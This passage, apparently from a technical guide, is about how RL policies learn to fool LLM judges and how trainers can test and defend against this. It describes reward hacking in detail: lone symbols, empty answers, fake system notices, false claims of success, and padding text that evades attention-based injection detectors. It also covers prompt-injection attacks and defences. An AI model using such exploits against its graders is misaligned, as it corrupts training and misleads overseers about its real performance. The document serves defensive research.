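The average for symbols hid large differences between individual symbols. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on 13%. In their runs on hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three and the original model in one. Across all the kinds of text they tested, a string's acceptance rate differed from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points, so trainers should record results for each string separately.

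Fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference between the two judges, because their prompts also differed. The original model's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question but lacked this instruction.

Larger models generally did better in Huang and colleagues' test, but there were exceptions. Qwen2.5-32B accepted a claim of correctness with an unfinished explanation on 16.6% of problems, while the 14B and 72B versions never did. The 72B version accepted only 1.2% of all the texts, but 10% of the fake system messages. A result for one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how another in the same family will do.

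The most robust judges were two xVerify models, which output a verdict without reasoning first. The larger one accepted 0.4% of the texts on average. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for 550 steps, so in this case the test before training correctly predicted the judge's robustness.

### What a result of zero can rule out

A judge that accepts none of 471 wrong answers with a certain text may still have a true false-positive rate above zero for that text. If the rate is r, the chance of no acceptances in 471 independent trials is (1 − r)^471. This chance is 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/471), or about 0.63%, so higher rates are unlikely. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same result. Two judges had a rate of 0% in the append test, but each was tested on 200 problems, so by the same formula their true rates could be as high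 as 1.5%.

The table shows what a rate of 0.63% would mean in a run with 256 responses per step.

| Propensity | Responses with the text per step | False rewards per step | False rewards in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 4% | 10.2 | 0.06 | 19 |
| 20% | 51.2 | 0.32 | 97 |
| 100% | 256 | 1.62 | 487 |

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation was 0.75%, or 1.92 rewards per step. A text that the judge rewards 0.63% of the time would stay below this level even if every response contained it. If the judge accepts 20% of answers overall, the text's average advantage would also be about −0.45, so training should make it rarer.

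This is reassuring, but only for the exact text, judge and questions tested. A rate of 0.63% could also mean that the judge always accepts the text on 0.63% of the questions, which would be about 14 questions in a training set of 2,229, the size Lyu and colleagues used. A policy might then learn to use the text only on questions like those, and the average rate would not reveal this.

Testing many texts also weakens the guarantee. If a judge accepts none of 14 texts in 471 trials each, a trainer can be 95% confident that the judge's acceptance rate is below about 1.2% for all 14. Lowering that limit to 0.1% for a single text would require about 3,000 different questions with no acceptances. Grading the same question several times doesn't help much, because a judge's verdicts on the same question tend to agree.

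Larger runs give a policy more chances to earn false rewards. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per step, so a text that appears in 4% of responses and has a false-positive rate of 0.63% would earn about two false rewards per step. It is unclear whether two would be enough for the text to spread, since each response has less influence on the update in a larger batch.

### What the test can miss

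A test can only include text that a person or a search program has come up with. Huang and colleagues' thirteen kinds don't include a second solved problem or an invented user requirement, although policies have produced both. Tests can also miss very simple text. Li and colleagues' search produced only strings of at least one token, but when they trained small policies against an unmodified Qwen3-30B judge in 20 runs, 88% of the 13,190 wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty. A trainer should therefore add an empty response and a solution cut off halfway to the test.

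A judge can do well on a test and still fail when used as the reward. In the replacement test, the strings fooled the judge General-Verifier on fewer than 4% of the problems in every dataset. But when Li and colleagues used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed, and it accepted wrong answers in about half of all responses. If a solution was cut off or had no answer, General-Verifier made up an answer in its own reasoning and approved that.

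Zhao and colleagues' test might have given a warning, because General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of competition mathematics problems. Yet Li and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of zero with the same ten phrases on problems from that dataset. The rate may have been zero because they limited judges to five tokens, whereas General-Verifier normally reasons before giving its verdict. If so, their test cut the judge off before it could make the mistake that ruined the training runs.

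Measuring accuracy on ordinary answers would not have filled these gaps. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, low accuracy predicted exploitation slightly worse than guessing would, scoring 0.379 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison covered only four judges, all between 93% and 99% accurate, so it doesn't show that accuracy never matters.

The test also uses wrong answers from the starting policy, but the policy's answers change during training. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps. Its responses then shortened rapidly and were empty by step 170. A trainer can repeat the append test at later checkpoints with the policy's new wrong answers, and add any unfamiliar text in its high-scoring responses to the list.

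## Restricting what the policy may write and what the judge reads

Once a test shows which texts a judge wrongly accepts, a trainer can try to keep them from reaching the judge. A *format constraint* is a rule about how a response is structured, which code enforces before or alongside grading. *Context isolation* means separating the policy's text from the judge's instructions, or showing the judge only the part it must grade. Most versions of both methods work without changing the judge, but they can lose correct answers, and some misleading text still gets through.

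### Answer fields and fallbacks

For a question with a short answer, the trainer can require the policy to put its answer in a marked field, such as the box used for final answers in mathematics, and send the judge only the contents of that field. In the train example, the judge would then compare 75 km/h with 72 km/h without seeing anything about the second train.

The code also needs a rule for responses with several fields. The script Lyu and colleagues used took the last one. If the policy boxed both answers in the train example, the judge would receive 50 km/h, the answer to the wrong problem. The response would fail despite the correct 72 km/h, so training would discourage adding a second problem. A script that took the first field would ignore the second problem, and training would neither reward nor discourage it. The strictest rule rejects every response that has two fields or any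 text after the field.

A trainer faces a similar choice with every format rule. The code can cut out the forbidden part and grade the rest, so an honest response isn't penalized. Or it can reject the whole response, which teaches the policy to follow the rule but also penalizes correct answers that break it by accident. If the code accepts seven answers in a group and rejects the eighth for a stray line after the field, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.47 even if its answer is right.

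The loss can be small when the policy already uses the format. Lyu and colleagues measured correctness with a separate checker that read only boxed answers. When they labelled 200 responses by hand, they disagreed with the checker on five, all of them correct answers outside a box. Weighted by how common each type of response was, agreement was 99.7%. But their policy had just learned the format from fine-tuning on mostly boxed answers. A policy that hadn't learned it would lose more rewards early in training.

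To avoid such losses, many scripts have a fallback for responses without a field. In these experiments, the fallback sent the judge the last 1,000 characters of the response. None of the 14 patterns contained a box, so every exploit in the runs reached the judge through the fallback. Rejecting responses without a box would have blocked them all, although the policy might then have learned to put a lone bracket inside the box.

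A policy can learn to exploit a fallback even if it rarely leaves out the field at first. To check their method, Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every unboxed answer. The policy was exploiting it by step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, an average of two per step and less than 1% of responses.

### Length caps

A cap on response length stops only exploits that need long responses. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments had a limit of 2,048 tokens, which was enough for a false refusal, invented rules and repeated self-praise. Lyu and colleagues allowed 1,536 tokens, but their policy's exploits needed only a few. Wang and colleagues penalised overlong responses, and their policy learned to claim that its answer had 7,000 words without writing them.

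Length caps may work better against attacks that depend on long text. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on language model judges, and also attacked a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform. Standard attacks had little effect on the commercial judge, but optimised text followed by a long suffix raised the scores it gave.

A length cap can also create a weakness, because it cuts some responses off before they reach an answer. General-Verifier, the judge that made up missing answers in its own reasoning, approved such unfinished solutions. The code should give an unfinished response a reward of zero without sending it to the judge. A tight cap on the answer field is usually safer than one on the whole response, since a policy may need many tokens to reason but few to state its answer.

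### Filters for symbols and words

Some filters reject responses that contain role markers (tokens or headings that show who is speaking) or words a judge might use for its verdict. How much they help depends on the judge, as the earlier comparison of Omni-Judge and a Qwen3 judge in *AdvJudge-Zero* showed. The table gives the full results of that filtering experiment, in which Li and colleagues counted how often each judge accepted at least one string in place of an answer.

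| Judge | All strings | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Omni-Judge's errors came mostly from text that resembled chat mark-up or the headings of a grading prompt. A filter can find this text because it has a recognisable form. The Qwen3 judge also accepted everyday words, which no filter can remove without removing them from honest answers too.

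The fall to 1.4% came from removing strings from the test set, which Li and colleagues did to find out which kinds caused the errors, so it does not show that a working filter would protect Omni-Judge this well. Their rules also covered ordinary uses of "answer", "yes" and "no", and would reject many correct solutions in training. When they tried a more practical filter on the Qwen3 judge, one that stripped special tokens and tidied the spaces, the judge's error rate was 97%, compared with 96% without the filter.

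When the unprotected Qwen3 judge supplied the reward, most of the wrong answers it accepted were empty, and only about 2% imitated chat mark-up. A line of code that rejects empty responses would therefore have caught far more of them than a filter for role markers. When Omni-Judge supplied the reward, a small policy never wrote the chat mark-up that could have fooled the judge, and training did not collapse.

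Filters that match exact spellings are also easy to get around. Among other patterns, Lyu and colleagues used a verdict in full-width letters, which look normal to a reader but are different characters to a program. Al Masoud and colleagues describe attacks that insert extra characters into words, which changes how a judge splits the words into tokens and makes harmful content harder for it to recognise. A filter should therefore convert look-alike characters to standard ones and remove invisible characters before it searches the text.

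### Banning one text at a time

The obvious response to an exploit is to ban it by rule. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four of their runs on hard questions with a detector that rejected every response containing one particular pattern. The judge graded the remaining responses as before.

In two runs, the researchers masked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The pattern that had spread first in the original runs still spread first, so the mask had blocked one that the policy wasn't going to exploit first anyway. In the other two runs, they masked the pattern that had originally spread first. This delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300, and the policy then exploited a different pattern.

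Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a fake system notice, but a claim that advanced methods had confirmed the answer spread instead, because its average advantage was higher. At the start, the judge accepted 26% of all answers. It accepted the notice on 30% of problems, for an average advantage of +0.09, and the claim on 61%, for an average advantage of +0.75.

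The detectors worked well. They flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions and agreed with human labels on all 150 responses in a blind check, so the bans would have caught very few correct answers. They failed to stop exploitation because each covered only one pattern, and the judge had other weaknesses that the policy could exploit.

The timing formula gives a rough idea of how many texts a trainer needs to ban. In the earlier table of four invented texts, the second solved problem should spread at about step 52. If a rule bans it, the claim of success should spread at about step 99. If another rule bans that too, the invented instruction and the polite closing line should take until about step 370, longer than a run of 300 steps. A trainer should therefore ban every text with a high exposure before training starts, rather than wait for each one to appear, though this covers only texts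 that somebody has tested.

### Giving the judge less to read

Extraction can work even when a response has no single short answer. The checker in *Gaia2* uses a language model only to grade free text. In a test on hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the checker passed were real successes, compared with 53% for a language model grading on its own. The checker also passed 95% of the real successes, compared with 83% for the language model. It also enforced the order and timing of actions, so the improvement may not come only from narrowing the judge's task. The remaining free text was still a weak point during training, so the developers added their style check.

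Grading each rubric criterion in a separate call stops a mistake about one criterion from influencing the next verdict, but every call still includes any extra text the policy wrote. It also requires many more calls. Wang and colleagues graded 4,096 responses per step with one call each. With ten criteria per question, separate calls would require 40,960 per step.

Asking the judge to quote evidence for each mark limits what it can credit. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade their finished policies and gave it each response as numbered lines. For every criterion about content, it had to copy one or two passages and give their line numbers. A script checked that each quotation matched the line exactly, including capital letters and punctuation.

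The judge's instructions seem to matter more than the script. In the earlier regrading by Qwen3-32B, the checks on quotations caused very little of the fall in scores. A quotation proves only that the text is in the response, and a judge can quote a claim of success as easily as a derivation. Wang and colleagues used these methods to evaluate policies, not to reward them, so no policy could learn what kind of sentence the judge accepts as evidence.

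### Keeping instructions apart from the response

The simplest way to separate the policy's text from the judge's instructions is to put delimiters around it. A trainer can also repeat the grading instructions after the response or warn the judge about manipulation. Li, Xu and colleagues compared these measures with several others on judges that grade machine translations. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the score more than any improvement in the translation could explain.

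| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Reduction (percentage points) | Honest grading preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 61% | −1 | 93% |
| Instructions repeated after the response | 64% | −4 | 92% |
| Warning in the prompt | 62% | −2 | 93% |
| StruQ format, without its training | 60% | 6 | 84% |
| Second language model as detector | 27% | 32 | 67% |
| Filter for surprising text | 28% | 32 | 43% |
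| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 17% | 43 | 30% |

A negative reduction means that slightly more attacks succeeded with the defence than without it. For the detector and the filter, the last column gives the share of honest responses they let through. For the other defences, it measures how well the judge kept its normal scores on honest responses.

None of the simple prompt changes helped, and every defence that stopped many attacks also badly disrupted the grading of honest responses. A detector that blocks a third of honest responses would seriously harm training. Blocking them at random would mostly slow learning, but if the detector tended to block a certain style, the policy would learn to avoid that style. These results cover a single task, and the rates varied a lot between the six translation directions.

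Delimiters also fail if a policy can imitate them. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues tested the judge General-Verifier on responses that contained fake headings, followed by a made-up reference answer and a matching student answer. At least one of ten such texts fooled the judge on 32% of competition problems but only 1% of school mathematics problems. The trainer's code should therefore remove anything in the response that matches a delimiter.

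#### Models trained to separate instructions from data

An ordinary model may still follow instructions inside delimited data, so some developers train models to ignore them. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. *StruQ* marks the request and the data with special delimiters, then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction, so that it learns to carry out the request and ignore that instruction. *SecAlign* gives the model two outputs for each example, one that answers the request and one that obeys the injected instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. For a judge, the request would be the grading rules and the data would be the policy's response.

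StruQ and SecAlign both did well in their developers' tests, and SecAlign allowed almost no successful attacks. Yang and colleagues then built stronger attacks using copies of the model saved during the defence's training. These attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign. A near-zero success rate in a standard test therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will withstand stronger attacks. The higher rates are not estimates of what would happen in training, though, because a policy would be very unlikely to write the optimised strings that these attacks used.

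An *instruction hierarchy* ranks instructions by who gave them. In OpenAI's version, system messages come first, followed by messages from the developer, the user and finally tools such as a search engine. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule as follows, starting from B₀, the set of all possible outputs:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

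Cᵢ is the set of outputs that the instructions at level i allow. Suppose the grading rules in the system message require a 2 for a wrong answer. The system message then allows only the output 2 for that answer. If the response contains an instruction to give a 9, the two sets don't overlap, and the judge should ignore the instruction.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind, using another model to write new attacks throughout training. They graded the outputs with code, partly because language model judges are prone to reward hacking. The share of conflicts the model handled correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. About one in eight of those adapted attacks still worked. The model's win rate against OpenAI's o1 on everyday requests fell from 71% to 66% after the training.

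Other models may do much worse. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), open models' scores on one benchmark fall by about half when instructions conflict. The paper also cites evidence that claims of expertise can override the instruction hierarchy in deployed models, which is a concern for judges because policies have learned to make similar claims. Liu and colleagues' reference judge had also learned to give the system message priority, but it still accepted the false refusals.

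### Why separation is not enough

Separating instructions from data can stop a judge from obeying commands in a response, but the judge can still be distracted by irrelevant material and give it weight. A web assistant can ignore commands on a page and use only the facts it needs, but a judge has to let the response influence the score because the response is what it is grading.

The rule for the instruction hierarchy doesn't help here, even when it works as intended. A second solved problem contains no instruction, so it allows every possible score. Cᵢ therefore contains all outputs, and Bᵢ is the same as Bᵢ₋₁. The mistake happens when the judge works out which score the grading rules call for. If the correct calculation about the second train leads the judge to conclude that the answer deserves an 8, it will still be following the system message when it gives an 8.

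*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that give instructions from attacks through content. Filters can recognise the instructions by the typical wording of commands, but catching attacks through content requires a different check, such as comparing the verdicts of several models.

Good separation also tells the judge who wrote each passage, so the judge can discount the policy's praise after a false ending as self-praise. This should help against false endings, but the judge can't discount everything the policy says about its own work, because some of it is useful evidence, such as a real check of the 75 km/h against the distance in the question. The judge still has to decide from the content whether a passage bears on the question.

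Extraction avoids the problem by removing the material. The table compares the two approaches for different kinds of text, assuming that each works perfectly.

| Text in the response | Judge ignores all instructions in the response | Judge sees only a short answer field |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give full marks | Stopped | Stopped, unless it fits in the field |
| A false ending followed by praise | Mostly stopped, though the praise may still count | Stopped |
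| An invented user requirement | Stopped only if the judge treats it as the policy's claim | Stopped |
| A claim of success | Not stopped | Stopped, unless it fits in the field |
| A second, solved problem | Not stopped | Stopped |
| A lone symbol or everyday word as the answer | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Showing the judge only the extracted answer stops more distractions, but it works only where code can separate the answer from the rest of the response. An essay, a proof or a piece of medical advice has no separate answer, because the whole text is the answer. For these tasks, a trainer can only narrow what the judge reads for each decision.

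### A design for short answers

Suppose the policy has to answer many questions like the one about the train, where the answer is a quantity. The following design keeps most added text away from the judge:

1. Ask the policy to reason as long as it needs and to finish with one answer field.
2. Convert look-alike characters to standard ones. Give a reward of zero if the response has no field, an empty field, more than one field or any text after the field.
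3. Give a reward of zero if the field contains anything but a number and a unit, or more than 20 characters.
4. Compare the field with the reference answer by code, and accept it if they match.
5. Send any remaining answer to the judge with the reference answer, but without the policy's reasoning.

A response that gives 75 km/h and continues with a second train fails step 2. A lone bracket or a claim of success fails step 3. An answer of 72 km/h passes step 4, so it isn't sent to the judge. The code may not match 1.2 km/min, which is the same speed, but the judge can still accept it in step 5.

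The design rejects some correct answers. "Seventy-two kilometres per hour" fails step 3, as does "72 km/h, or 20 m/s". A correct solution that reaches the token limit before the answer field fails step 2. Before training, the trainer can collect a few hundred correct responses from the starting policy and count how many each step rejects. If step 3 rejects 5% because they state two units, it may be better to loosen the rule or state it in the question.

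The most dangerous loophole is a fallback added later to recover these answers. If the judge receives all of a response that lacks the field, or just the last 1,000 characters, added text can reach the judge again. Training can then reward the policy for leaving out the field. It would be safer to correct the policy's formatting with a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

The contents of the field remain a risk. Step 3 is strict only because the answers are quantities. If the answer can be a name, a formula or a sentence, the rule has to allow ordinary words, which some judges accept as correct. The trainer should therefore run the replacement test with texts that pass steps 2 and 3. The judge also doesn't read the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution. With four answer options, a policy that guesses would be right a quarter of the time.

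### A design for essays

For an essay, the judge has to read most of the text, so the design limits how each passage can earn credit. One of the questions in Wang and colleagues' training data asks how the pH of water depends on temperature. Its rubric gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and isn't always 7, 9 points for mentioning that the splitting of water molecules into ions absorbs heat, and 4 points for noting that a pH value should be reported with its temperature. With only these three criteria, a design could work as follows:

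1. Fix the criteria before the policy writes anything, using only the user's request.
2. Set a word limit, and remove role markers and anything that resembles a heading from the judge's prompt.
3. Split the essay into numbered lines. For each criterion, ask the judge to copy the lines that meet it.
4. Check by code that each quotation appears in the essay.
5. In a new call, show the judge only the question, the criterion and the quotation, and ask whether the quotation meets the criterion.

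Step 1 keeps invented requirements out of the rubric because the rubric doesn't use the policy's version of the request. Step 5 has the judge make its final decision without seeing the rest of the essay. Wang and colleagues did not test this step, but it follows from the argument for extraction, since a judge that sees only a quotation can't be swayed by praise elsewhere in the essay.

Suppose an essay states that pure water has a pH of 7 only at 25 °C, and then claims that it has fully explained the role of heat and reported all values correctly. A careless judge might award all 23 points. Under this design, the first statement earns 10 points. The other two criteria earn nothing, because the judge can quote only the essay's claim about itself, which doesn't mention that the process absorbs heat or that a pH value needs a temperature. The score is 10 / 23 = 0.43.

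The main loophole is in criteria that no single passage can meet, such as good organisation or a suitable tone. Wang and colleagues' prompt let GPT-4o-mini mark a criterion as a property of the whole response and leave out the quotation. A misled judge could use this exemption to credit content that isn't there. The trainer, not the judge, should decide in advance which criteria are exempt.

Giving those criteria a low weight helps less than it seems, because GRPO turns even a small score difference into a large advantage when the responses in a group otherwise score the same.

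Criteria about omissions have the same problem. One medical rubric in the same study deducts 5 points if the response doesn't advise seeing a professional when certain symptoms get worse. The judge can't quote missing advice. The trainer can reverse the criterion so that the response earns points for giving the advice, which the judge can quote.

Good essays can also lose points when a short quotation doesn't show an idea that the writer develops over several paragraphs. An exact comparison will fail if the judge changes an apostrophe while copying, so the code should ignore differences in punctuation and spacing. To estimate the loss, the trainer can run the design on essays that experts have marked and read the cases where it removed credit.

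The design also takes a lot of compute. With ten criteria, it needs up to 20 calls per essay, or about 82,000 per step for the 4,096 responses in Wang and colleagues' runs. It checks only whether the essay contains a suitable sentence for each criterion, so a policy could learn to write one sentence for each likely criterion, with no argument to connect them, and still earn nearly full marks.

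## Checking where the judge's attention goes

A judge that grades essays has to read nearly everything the policy writes, so misleading text can still reach it. A trainer with access to the judge's internals could record its attention weights and flag responses that draw too much attention away from the question and the grading rules. Researchers developed this method to detect prompt injection in assistants and agents. No published study appears to have tested it on a judge grading text that a policy learned to write in training.

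### How Attention Tracker works

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 across the tokens it attends to. The weights at the last token of the prompt matter most here, because the model predicts the first token of its output from that position.

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that some heads move their weight from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack. They called this the *distraction effect* and built a detector on it:

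1. For each head h, add up the weights from the last token to all the tokens of the instruction. Call this sum A(h).
2. Measure A(h) on 30 ordinary sentences, and again after adding a simple order to ignore the instruction.
3. Keep the heads in which A(h) reliably falls under the attack.
4. For a new input, average A(h) over the heads in this set H. The result is the *focus score*.
5. Flag the input if its focus score is below a threshold.

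The rule for step 3 and the formula for step 4 are:

keep h if (mean − k × SD) on clean inputs > (mean + k × SD) on attacked inputs

focus score = (1 / |H|) × Σ A(h), summed over the heads in H

SD is the standard deviation of A(h), and k was 4 by default. Suppose one head averages 0.60 on clean inputs (SD 0.03) and 0.20 on attacked ones (SD 0.04). The rule keeps this head because 0.60 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.48 is greater than 0.20 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.36. Suppose a second head falls from 0.50 to 0.25, with an SD of 0.05 in both cases. The rule drops it, even though its average has halved, because 0.50 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.30 is less than 0.25 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.45.

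This rule kept only 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or about three. On one dataset, these heads gave an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all the heads together. AUC is the probability that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random clean input. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. The best detector trained specifically on injections scored 0.97 and 0.90, respectively. Attention Tracker needed no extra model calls, since the model computes the attention weights anyway.

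A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the chosen threshold will work. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured an AUC of 1.00 for Attention Tracker on a benchmark made from exam questions, but the detector missed 69% of the attacks at the threshold used. All the attacks scored lower than the clean inputs, but most attacks still scored above the threshold.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tried the method on Gemma-2-9B with emails written to make an assistant leak private data. A strict threshold missed many attacks. A looser one caught 87% of one kind of attack and 69% of another, with a false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, a training step with 256 honest responses would produce about 26 false alarms.

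### Tests on agents

Hung and colleagues concluded that heads chosen using their 30 sentences would work on other data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this on agents, which often read long, structured output from tools. They used the same five models and treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. They also corrected an error in the original code that could shift the boundary between instruction and data by a token.

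For each head, they calculated the instruction's share of the weight on both parts, as the original code does:

focus = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(data))

They also proposed a trained classifier, AttnDA. Attention Tracker counts every selected head equally and ignores the rest. AttnDA uses all the heads and gives each a weight of roughly:

(mean focus under attack − mean focus on clean inputs) / (sum of the two variances)

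A head therefore counts more if its focus changes a lot and varies little otherwise. The table shows the average AUC over the five models, first with the simple sentences as training data and then with examples from the test's own dataset.

| Test | Attention Tracker, simple sentences | AttnDA, simple sentences | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short injections) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
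| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool output) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agents at work) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, the original Attention Tracker did little better than guessing. With Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well. In Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, attacks raised the focus of 42% of heads on this dataset. Attention Tracker can't use those heads because it detects only drops in focus.

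AttnDA's 0.94 shows that attention can still provide a useful signal, but the classifier needs training examples from the setting where it will be used. When it was trained on any of the other three datasets, its AUC on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65. The AgentDojo results are also uncertain, because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 samples for training and testing combined.

*AlignSentinel* (2026) similarly criticizes Attention Tracker for averaging a few heads, which discards information, and for relying on a single threshold, which is hard to carry over to new inputs. It also trains a classifier on the attention weights between individual tokens of the input and the instruction.

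### Tests on newer models

A detector can respond to the presence of an injection or to its effect on the model. To separate the two, Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran 2,000 injections on each of two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Language model judges rated 800 of the attacks successful on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey then split the attacks into successful and failed groups and measured how well five internal signals distinguished each group from the same 1,000 clean inputs.

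| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe (trained on agents that had read an injection) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion (whether the data resembles a system message inside the model) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens (concepts such as "fake" or "injection" in the model's internal state) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
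| PIShield (trained to tell clean from injected prompts) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks but much worse at detecting failed ones. PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones, perhaps because a model can easily recognise a blatant injection and then refuse to follow it. Attention Tracker's pattern is more useful to a trainer, since text that doesn't change the judge's score earns no reward.

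Attention may not explain the whole difference. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma, with stronger versions that worked. The stronger versions had an extra sentence telling the model to carry out the injected instruction, so the successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in wording and length. All the attacks contained instructions, so the results provide little evidence about a second solved problem, which contains no instructions.

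### Adapting the check to a judge

#### Which tokens count as the instruction

In a judge's prompt, the trusted text (the question, the grading criteria and any reference answer) corresponds to the instruction, and the response corresponds to the data. The judge prompts that Lyu and colleagues used put all of this into one user message, so the trainer's code should record where each part begins and ends as it fills in the template. Searching for the question afterwards could find a copy that the policy wrote in its response. The trusted text should probably exclude the closing line about the output format, since that line comes right before the last token and may draw attention weight whatever the response contains.

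Keeping separate scores for the question, the criteria and the reference also helps. An invented requirement might take weight from the question and the criteria but not the reference, and an average over all three could hide this.

A low score is weaker evidence of distraction in a judge than in an assistant, because a judge has to study the response closely. The trainer should compare each score with the scores of honest responses to the same question. Other answers in the same GRPO group are convenient for this, but none will stand out if they all contain the distracting text. Saved responses from the starting policy avoid this problem.

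A high score doesn't prove that the judge is grading well either, since a judge that solves the question itself instead of assessing the response may well give the question a lot of weight. The check also can't catch the empty responses in the runs by Li and colleagues, because those responses contain no text to draw attention.

The trainer should choose the heads again for each judge and task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 17 heads involved in grading grammar and 25 in grading the similarity of two sentences, and the heads had different roles in the two tasks. Wrong answers from the append test are suitable training data, especially those that the judge rejected without the added text but accepted with it.

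#### Where to read the weights

If the judge gives its verdict immediately, the obvious place to measure its attention is the last token of the prompt. But some judges begin with other words even when they should answer directly. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that three Qwen3 judges did this on 12% to 49% of comparisons, while Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on less than 3%. The trainer should measure this rate first, because the attention weights at the last prompt token may have little to do with the verdict when the judge writes something else before it.

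Judges that reason first need a different approach. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that such a judge commits itself in its reasoning and merely copies the decision into the verdict. At the verdict token, much of the attention may therefore be on the judge's own reasoning, which could already contain the mistake. It makes more sense to average the weights over the reasoning. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives a suitable formula, which it uses to link a model's reasoning to regions of an image:

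a(S, R) = (1 / (|S| × |R|)) × Σₜ Σᵢ A(t, i)

S is the set of reasoning tokens, R is a part of the prompt, and A(t, i) is the weight that an attention head at reasoning token t gives to prompt token i. If the judge answers immediately, S contains only the last token of the prompt. If the reasoning is long, the trainer can calculate a separate average for each sentence, so that averaging over hundreds of tokens doesn't hide one decisive sentence.

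#### Correcting for length

The formula also divides by the length of R, because a longer response has more tokens that can receive attention weight. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly with Llama-3-8B, but a judge may have to grade responses many times longer than its question.

In a made-up example, the trusted part of the prompt for the train problem has 150 tokens. One attention head gives 2 units of weight to each of those tokens, 1 unit to each token of an ordinary answer, and 3 units to each token of a second train problem. The raw focus is the trusted part's share of the total weight, and the corrected focus uses the average weight per token instead.

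| Response | Tokens | Weight on trusted part | Weight on response | Raw focus | Corrected focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100 | 300 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Long, honest answer | 600 | 300 | 600 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Short answer and second train | 250 | 300 | 550 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The raw focus makes the long, honest answer look the most suspicious, while the corrected focus gives both ordinary answers the same score and singles out the response with the second train.

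But the policy can exploit this correction by adding dull filler. If it adds 400 tokens that get half a unit of weight each, the average weight per response token falls from 2.2 to about 1.15, and the corrected focus rises to 0.63, close to that of an honest answer. Scoring each paragraph separately prevents this, since the second train alone would still have a corrected focus of 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40. However, honest paragraphs can also draw a lot of weight, for example if they contain the final answer or a difficult step.

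### Practical limits

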